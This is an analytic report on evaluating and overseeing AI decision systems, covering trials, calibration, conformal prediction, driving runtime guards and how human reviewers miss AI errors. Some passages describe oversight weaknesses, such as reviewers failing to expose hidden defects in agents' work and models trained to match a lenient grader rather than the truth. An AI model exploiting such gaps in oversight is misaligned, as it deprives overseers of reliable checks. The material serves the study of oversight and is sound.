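Even when a model's own decisions produce the outcomes, luck can hide its quality for a long time. Suppose a trading model is right 52% of the time and the developer wants to distinguish this from 50%. At the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent decisions needed is

n ≈ (1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / 0.02² ≈ 4,900

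Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from a fixed baseline of 50% would take only about 200 decisions. Distinguishing a model with a 52% success rate from one with a 50% rate takes about 9,800 decisions from each, because the difference is smaller and both rates have to be estimated.

At 20 trades a day, 4,900 trades take about a year. But trades on the same day often rise or fall on the same news, so they contain less information than 4,900 independent ones. The model or the market may also change during that year, which makes the early results less relevant. Even a reliable 52% success rate does not guarantee a profit, since the average loss may be larger than the average gain.

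Some outcomes also arrive late. Better treatment of high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later. A developer can measure blood pressure after a month instead, but lower blood pressure is only a proxy for better health.

### When judges and outcomes disagree

Asking a judge whether a decision looks sensible is much quicker than checking it against later outcomes. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) compared a model judge's scores with a standard that used later results. Several systems read the records of 800 university students and recommended either an action, such as a call from a tutor, or no action. The model judge gave a higher score to a system that searched a database than to one that retrieved text summaries (0.818 against 0.743). But the database system chose the standard's action in 56% of cases, against 65% for the other system.

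This is weak evidence about real outcomes, because the standard was a rule Atkinson wrote, based on each student's final result and details such as marks and late submissions. The proposed system learned from the same rule, and Atkinson works for the company behind it. No student received the recommended help, so the records can't show whether a tutor's call would have changed anything.

Some of the figures also conflict. In one table, GPT-4o matched the rule for 89.8% of students on day 56 of the course when it received structured student data. In another, its rate of recommending action was 43.6 percentage points higher than the rule's, which would limit its agreement with the rule to 56.4%. The order of the systems also changes between passages, although the reversal between the database and text-retrieval systems appears throughout.

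*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, provides stronger evidence that a decision can look better on paper than to someone who has met the patient. Health workers at two clinics wrote care plans for 660 patients, then revised them after reading a language model's feedback. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, then compared the two plans without being told which was which.

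For 59 selected patients, academic doctors also reviewed the written plans. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had treated those patients found errors in 93% of the original plans, and the rate was 4 points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the 450 patients in the main comparison, the reduction was about one point.

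Laboratory results didn't show a clear benefit either. The feedback led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and the health workers missed about as many real cases as before. Even so, they were enthusiastic and reported better care in 95% of consultations.

The academic doctors may have been impressed by better notes, or they may have understood long-term risks, especially from high blood pressure, that the treating physicians underrated. Nobody carried out the health workers' plans, so the study can't show whose judgment would have led to better health.

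### Randomised trials of decision support

A randomised trial compares outcomes for people who do and do not get the new system. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so evaluators don't need to estimate the old decision-maker's probabilities.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide primary care after a three-year diploma, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses.

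Expert reviewers again preferred the assisted work. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, favouring the tool, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 included 1, meaning no effect. These results make a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still possible.

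An earlier study in the same clinic network was more encouraging. OpenAI, which worked on it with the clinics, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors across 39,849 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) estimated that the tool would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Both results could be right, because many errors don't cause a treatment to fail within two weeks. About 98% of patients in the trial avoided failure without the tool, so the tool could improve that outcome only slightly.

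Harmful advice can also offset some of the benefit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of 1,469 Kenyan patient records from 2024, found actively harmful recommendations in 115 consultations. In 118, the clinician's first notes contained a risk that was entirely absent from the final version.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They calculated that they needed 9,000 patients, partly because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so provide less information than independent ones. Detecting modest changes in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, could require more than 100,000. The team enrolled the last patient in July 2025 and published the results in June 2026. OpenAI had released several newer models by then, so a clinic choosing a tool that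 summer would probably not have chosen the one tested in the trial.

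## Deciding which outputs can be used without review

A good average result in a trial doesn't show which outputs need checking, and checking all of them uses up much of the time the model saves. If each output had a reliable confidence figure, a firm could review the doubtful ones and use the rest directly.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If half the answers have 90% confidence but 70% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

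Calibrated confidence does not always help in choosing which answers to review. A model that is right on 70% of questions and assigns 70% confidence to every answer has no calibration error, but its right and wrong answers get the same confidence. To be useful for this, confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The simplest way to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct is to ask the model how confident it is. A developer can also ask the same question many times and count how often the most common answer appears, or have the same model or a second one check the answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared these signals for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among samples, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the model's check of its own answer. All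 three correlations are weak, and 50 questions are too few to rank the signals.

Repeated sampling exposes random mistakes but not those the model makes every time. If the model has learned the wrong limitation period, it may repeat that error in all 50 samples. In Ding's main study, the larger GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a smaller check on three Claude models found similar overconfidence.

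A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. If three checkers each miss 20% of errors independently, all three would miss the same error 0.8% of the time, but if they all miss the same errors, that rises to 20%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a standard set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models shared their errors more often.

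The pattern also appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The vote gave weak and strong models equal weight, which probably explains part of the gap. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes couldn't show which one.

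### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an output is right, d the reviewer's catch rate, C the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost when

(1 − p) × d × C > R

Suppose an error costs $50,000, a review costs $300 and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. Review breaks even when the chance of an error is 300 / (0.6 × 50,000), or 1%, so the firm should review any output with less than 99% confidence. At 95% confidence, a $300 review prevents $1,500 in losses on average. If an error costs only $2,000, the threshold falls to 75%.

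*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) gives a similar rule without a catch rate, which amounts to assuming that reviewers catch every error. That would put the threshold in the first example at 99.4%. A less effective reviewer lowers the threshold because each review prevents fewer errors, even though more errors remain. A firm therefore needs to measure its reviewers' catch rate, and should also count the cost of reviewers changing correct answers.

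A firm that uses a 99% threshold needs very precise confidence figures. By the rule of three, it would have to check about 300 outputs from the high-confidence group and find no errors to be 95% sure that the group's error rate was below 1%.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the model no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and used the reward

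reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate confidence. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the wrong answer has only 10% confidence, it earns −0.01.

For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

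The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its true chance of being right, p. The average is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every confidence penalty encourages the model to choose that answer. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns about −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0.

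Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

An error of 0.37 at 63% accuracy is what a model would get by claiming near-certainty every time. The confidence reward cut this error to 0.03 on the training task with little loss of accuracy. But 0.03 is still large compared with a 1% margin, and 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is far too large. The new confidence figures were also only moderately good at separating right answers from wrong ones. In a pair with one of each, the right answer would have the higher figure about 69% of the time.

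Later work found weaknesses in such rewards. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that the Brier reward gives 0 to any answer stated with 0% confidence, whether it is correct or wrong. It proposes a reward that always leaves a gap between correct and wrong answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed confidence rewards lowered accuracy, mostly on the harder questions.

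Confidence rewards can also suit real-time decisions, because they need only the result of the chosen action. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the example of routing a message to one department.

### Calibrated to what?

In mathematics, c comes from an answer key, but when no test exists it comes from the grader, so training calibrates the model's confidence to the grader's verdicts rather than the truth. Suppose a model judge accepts 99.5% of memos of a certain kind, but lawyers would accept only 90%. The model gets the highest reward by stating 99.5% confidence, and the firm in the example above would skip a $300 review worth $3,000.

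A grader that is too strict causes the opposite problem. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, used matches with reference answers to choose between ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. Exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers. The chosen adjustments looked much better than the raw confidence under exact matching, but were worse when people judged the answers. With an 80% threshold, the adjusted scores led to accepting 57 fewer correct answers per 100 and rejecting only 8 more wrong ones. A repeat on fresh questions found a much smaller loss that could be due to chance.

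Expert labels can correct a judge to some extent. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used about a hundred labels to adjust a model judge's probabilities, then used the judge to train a model on mathematics without reference answers. The model gained 4.65 points on a standard test, the same as when it was trained with the answer key. But the judge's calibration failed on problems that the model mostly got wrong, which is where a law firm would most need a warning.

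### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed rate of including the right one. For predicting whether a court will find a violation, it works as follows:

1. Set aside past cases with known outcomes that played no part in training.
2. For each case, calculate a misfit score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome.
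3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Put the n scores in order from lowest to highest, and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new case, keep every outcome whose misfit score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 past cases and a miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps every outcome whose predicted probability is at least 30%. A prediction of 80% for a violation and 20% against leaves only the violation, which the firm might use without review. A prediction of 60% and 40% leaves both outcomes, so the case goes to a person.

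If the new case is drawn in the same way as the past ones, the misfit score of its true outcome is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, which leaves more outcomes in the set.

But the 90% is an average over all cases, and the rate can be lower for cases with only one outcome left. A set with both outcomes always includes the correct one, so all the errors fall among the single-outcome sets. If half the cases have both outcomes, up to 20% of the single predictions can be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

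A memo has too many acceptable wordings to list. Developers can instead use past cases to set a confidence level below which the system abstains (declines to answer), like the solvers that declined uncertain tax cases. A common guarantee limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, and counts abstentions as harmless. If the limit is 10% and the system answers only a fifth of the questions, half of its answers could be wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that users need a guarantee about the answers they receive.

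An error target also sets a minimum abstention rate. If a model is wrong on 20% of questions and the firm will accept errors in 5% of the answers it uses, the model must abstain on at least (0.20 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or about 16%, of the questions, even with a perfect error detector. Filtering by real confidence scores also removes some correct answers, so the abstention rate has to be higher.

The guarantee again applies only to correctness as the labels define it. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, tested systems that turn questions into database queries. They labelled a query correct if it returned the expected result on one database, which a wrong query can do by chance. The guarantee was meant to limit wrong answers to 10% of questions, but two experts put the rate at 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another.

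### When new cases are different

The counting argument fails if new cases differ from the past ones. A threshold set on residential leases may be too low for commercial leases, where the model makes more mistakes. A new statute can also make the threshold too low, as can further training, which changes the model's scores.

The damage is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain prediction tasks, none of which used language models, through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The rate at which the sets included the right answer fell by less than 1% in some tasks and more than 70% in others. Standard measures detected a change in all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of how bad the failure would be.

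*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new question. On multiple-choice tests, this brought the sets of possible answers closer to their target rate of containing the correct one. The weighting can't help much when no past case resembles the new question.

### Trials in law and medicine

Saka, who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested this kind of sorting on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. With a target accuracy of 95%, the system decided 14% of cases without review and got 96.8% of those right. It sent the other 86% to a person, including 96.3% of the cases it would have got wrong. That is only about 10 percentage points more of the errors than sending the same number of cases at random would have caught.

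The court found a violation in 90% of the cases. For the other 10%, the system missed its accuracy target in 46% of repeated tests. This part of the study seems to have used scores based on word frequencies instead of a language model.

Saka did use language models on a smaller set of 200 cases, half of them violations. With Claude Opus 4.8's own probabilities, 51% of cases were decided without review, and 7.3% of all cases were both unreviewed and wrong. Combining the model's scores for each paragraph of the facts reduced these figures to 21.5% and 4.7%. These figures imply that the share of unreviewed decisions that were wrong rose from 14% to about 22%, so the combined method let fewer errors through mainly by sending more cases to review, although Saka presents it as safer.

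A system can meet its overall accuracy guarantee and still perform badly for some groups. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o whether intensive-care patients with kidney failure would die in hospital. They sampled 30 answers per patient and aimed for prediction sets that included the true outcome 90% of the time. The sets did so for 90.4% of patients overall, but for 99.7% of those who died and only 81.1% of those who survived.

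Two-thirds of the sets included both outcomes, so all the misses were in the other third, where about 29% of the single predictions were wrong. The model rarely made a single prediction for survivors, and when it did, it wrongly predicted death about 94% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome could correct this imbalance, but each threshold would then be based on fewer past cases.

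### Guards for decisions made in fractions of a second

Since nobody has time to review a driving decision, engineers can put a runtime guard between the model and the car's controls. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a long-established design in which a monitor switches control between a capable but untrusted controller and a simple, safe one.

The monitor can use a simple rule, such as braking whenever the time to collision falls below two seconds. Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing it, so a 15-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second leaves 1.5 seconds. The monitor would stop the car in this case, whatever the model's output.

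In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added this two-second rule to LMDrive, a driving system built on a language model, and tested it on 16 simulated routes. The driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for violations, fell from 32.5 to 22.0. The rule repeatedly triggered the brakes when there was no real danger, so the car stopped and restarted until it ran out of time. Its violation record also got worse.

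False vetoes matter because nearly all decisions are safe. At ten decisions a second, a guard that wrongly vetoes one safe action in a thousand does so about every 100 seconds. Each false veto can make the car block traffic or brake hard in front of another vehicle.

A monitor can interfere with driving even if it never takes over. Li and colleagues tested another monitor, which checked whether the planned path matched the instruction to turn left or right. It never took over in 96 logged runs, but it did limit how sharply the car could steer. When the model received clearer descriptions of hazards, it tried sharper evasive turns, and adding the monitor lowered its score from 40.5 to 35.7. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the steering limit cutting those turns short, although the margins of error for the two scores overlap slightly.

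*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows how much depends on the fallback. Its main test used a driving model that is not a language model, on simulated routes that include unusual hazards:

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With a rule-based veto | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With the veto and better detection of hazards | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery planning as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

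The veto prevented most collisions but left the car few options besides slowing down or stopping. Recovery planning lets a language model choose another manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around an obstacle, which must satisfy the same rules before the car carries it out. With recovery planning, the car completed more routes but had more collisions than when it stopped. The language model also takes seconds to choose, so it can't handle emergencies that need an immediate response.

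*AutoAgent0* also compared six other guards on a subset of the routes, and all six lowered the success rate, from 63.8% to between 46.3% and 61.3%. The lowest rate came from a guard that slowed the car whenever the driving model's own scores suggested uncertainty.

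## What human reviewers catch and miss

Sending a doubtful output to a person helps only if the person notices what is wrong with it. Suppose a law firm's model writes 1,000 memos, 50 of them wrong. A lawyer who reviews them all and catches 60% of the wrong ones finds 30 and approves the other 20.

Suppose a model writes 50 wrong memos in 1,000 and a lawyer catches 60% of them, so 20 reach clients. A better model might write only 20 wrong memos in 1,000, and at the same catch rate 8 would reach clients. But the lawyer may start to read faster, because only one memo in 50 is now wrong instead of one in 20. If the catch rate drops to 30%, 14 wrong memos reach clients, so the model makes 60% fewer errors but clients receive only 30% fewer. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research in which human inspectors missed rare targets disproportionately often, and an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which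 keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as the AI becomes more accurate.

Checking less can also be a sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who decides how many minutes, V, to spend on each output:

catch rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

Here κ is the average time it takes to find an error when there is one. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10 minutes, and a missed error leads to 600 minutes of lost time later. Further checking is worth the time only while the chance of an undetected error is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

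| Model's error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |

In this model of checking, a more accurate AI saves time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85%. This result depends on the catch-rate formula, which assumes that steady reading will eventually find any error.

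Reviewers who trust the AI too much miss more errors. If the true error rate is 5% but the reviewer believes it is 0.5%, checking seems pointless and every error gets through. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, not a human one, on business briefs that each contained nine figures. When told that the drafting model made one-tenth as many errors as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and missed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none.

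### Planted errors in medicine

The clearest measurements of human reviewers come from medicine, where researchers have put known errors into AI outputs. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a false statement or a potentially harmful omission. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with these errors adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25% to 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Four errors are too few to show which kinds doctors miss most.

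Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

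The doctors given only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both got sound advice, the gaps between them on the other three were about twice as large as the gaps between these averages. The trial is evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show how many of the cases with faulty advice the doctors would have got right alone.

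*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in real clinics in which the notes of doctors who used an AI system were nearly indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence that doctors don't simply copy everything, but the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't measure how often doctors catch them.

### Lawyers and law students working with AI

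*From Process to Evidence* finds no body of evidence on how often people catch errors in legal AI's work. Randomised studies with law students come closest, but they measure the quality of the finished work, not the share of errors the students caught.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied debt cases in which the defendant never responds and the court must check the creditor's papers itself. They first audited 188 cases in which the Superior Court of Los Angeles had granted judgment, and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that needed correcting before judgment. The court's attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, while the team's trained assistants took 14.1 minutes.

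The team then built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and cites the relevant passage or table in the file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The largest gains were on requirements that took extensive searching, where students made up to 62% fewer errors. The assistant therefore helped students find evidence that a tired reader might miss. Still, accuracy could improve on average even if students sometimes followed wrong advice, and the students had more time and resources than court staff do.

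The choice of tool also affects how much invented material remains in the finished work. *Legal AI past the productivity question* (AI World, 2026) describes a trial in which Schwarcz and colleagues had law students complete six tasks with a tool that retrieves legal sources, with the reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. Invented material appeared about as often in work done with the retrieval tool as in work done without AI. The reasoning model improved the depth of analysis but introduced inventions that the students evidently didn't remove. Productivity rose by 38% to 140% on five of the tasks.

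### Errors on the page and omissions

A reviewer can catch a false citation by looking it up, but a missing case gives the reviewer nothing to look up. *From Process to Evidence* argues that reviewing the output can't reveal an omission, even in principle, and that the only way to find one is to redo the work the tool was meant to do. A New York judge quoted in the paper described a common omission, in which AI-drafted filings ignore the controlling decisions of the local appeal court.

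An experienced lawyer may know without any research that a lease memo should discuss notice periods, and a standard checklist can prompt the same thought. But neither experience nor a checklist helps with an unexpected document in the client's file, such as a side letter that changes the notice period. Somebody has to read the file to find it.

Some tools are designed to do part of that reading. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes one that flags omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of witness testimony for a person to check. Omissions are easier to define here than in open-ended research because the source is a single transcript.

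Redoing all the work would use up the time the AI saved. A firm could instead have lawyers redo a random sample from scratch and compare the results. This would catch few individual omissions, but it would show how common they are and which types of task produce them.

### What changes the catch rate

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about a clinical threshold 38 times, and right advice led them to correct a wrong one 29 times. Time pressure didn't change how often they followed wrong advice, which stayed at about 7% of all assessments, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did. The 7% includes assessments where the advice was right, so it isn't the rate at which pathologists failed to catch wrong advice.

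**Expertise.** *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found strong effects used online workers with no stake in the result. The radiologists were also doing a familiar task, so expertise evidently reduces the problem but doesn't guarantee a good catch rate.

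**Seeing the answer first.** *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. This seems a good precaution, but the reviewer must redo much of the work, and decisions may not improve overall. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the combination wasn't clearly better than the AI alone.

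The order matters most for the doubtful outputs that a system sends to people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. One form of help, top-2 assistance, showed people the model's output directly. It raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. The model got 76 of the 122 wrong, so the help was less effective on most of the questions that needed a person.

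In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with links to its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 correct ones.

Before giving a final answer, each doctor judged whether the sources supported the AI. When the AI was wrong, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where the sources didn't seem to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where a source did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign the misleading sources at random, so those questions may have been harder. The result still suggests that a real source cited for the wrong point is more dangerous than a missing one. The citation tests described earlier found that programs also detect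 this error poorly.

Showing reviewers evidence seems safer than showing them an argument for the answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

**Warnings about particular outputs.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the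 two warnings. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones, which they might make themselves.

**Planted test errors.** A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by mixing known errors into ordinary work and removing them before anything goes out. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may keep reviewers more alert. A reviewer who catches 6 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, while catching 60 of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones and include omissions, or the measured rate will be too high.

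### Critiques and debates written by models

A reviewer who can't judge an answer alone might do better if another model points out the answer's flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, but the critics also invented problems. Invented problems waste the reviewer's time and may lead to changes to a correct answer.

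In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When people instead read one model arguing for a single answer, which was correct half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

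The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was still low. With the 92 judges implied by the percentages, 57.6% isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started lower than the other, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate was less reliable when models were the judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In an earlier study, however, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges given human personas reached 78.5% accuracy with debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, compared with 70.1% for people.

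*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic situation, in which people know the model is usually right. In the study, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the model. The model alone got 75%, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

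Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no clear overall benefit. In a second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The conversations used GPT-3.5, an old model, but a more persuasive model's mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to find.

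The results don't directly contradict each other, because neither answer in the debate experiment was presumed right, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants had good reason to defer. Reviewers at a law firm usually have good reason to defer too. The firm could have a model argue against each memo without telling the reviewer which side the original model took, but nobody seems to have tested this on long legal work with known errors.

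### Supervising decisions that can't wait

A driving model acts too quickly for a person to approve each decision, and people are slow to take back control. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 85 metres in 6.1 seconds. People respond faster in an emergency, but they may grab the wheel before they understand what is happening.

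A runtime guard therefore has to handle immediate danger, while people supervise remotely. One person can help several cars if each only occasionally needs advice, such as how to get past a blocked lane. Suppose one person supervises 20 cars and each needs two minutes of help every two hours. The supervisor is busy a third of the time, so roughly one request in three has to wait. If a power cut knocks out the traffic lights and all 20 cars ask for help at once, the last one waits 38 minutes, so every car must be able to reach a safe place and wait there without help.

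The supervisor or a regulator also needs the power to stop a whole fleet from driving in conditions it handles badly, as California did with Waymo's cars on freeways. This doesn't prevent the first failure, but it can prevent many later ones.

Reviewing decisions afterwards helps to decide when to use that power. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures. If one decision in 10,000 is wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no errors about 90% of the time. Reviewers should therefore start with near misses, hard braking and interventions by the guard, then add a random sample to look for problems that these signals miss.

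Software agents often work slowly enough for a person to step in, and many companies rely on this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. But in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected outputs but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

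Showing an agent's work more clearly may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but were no more accurate.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association uses human review in a system that drafts binding decisions. The association launched the system, called the AI Arbitrator, on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes that parties argue only on documents, according to Sinnott of the law firm Gowling WLG. Both sides have to agree to use it.

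The system summarises the parties' submissions, and the parties say whether the summaries are right. The system then drafts an award, as Mayer Brown (2025) describes. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final decision. The system is limited to documents, which excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is believable.

Having the parties check the summary is a sensible way to prevent omissions, because each side knows its own case and has a strong reason to complain if an argument is missing. But they check it before the award is drafted, so they can't catch mistakes in the award's reasoning. That is left to the arbitrator, who reads the finished draft before forming a view of the case, and people who work in that order tend to defer to the draft.

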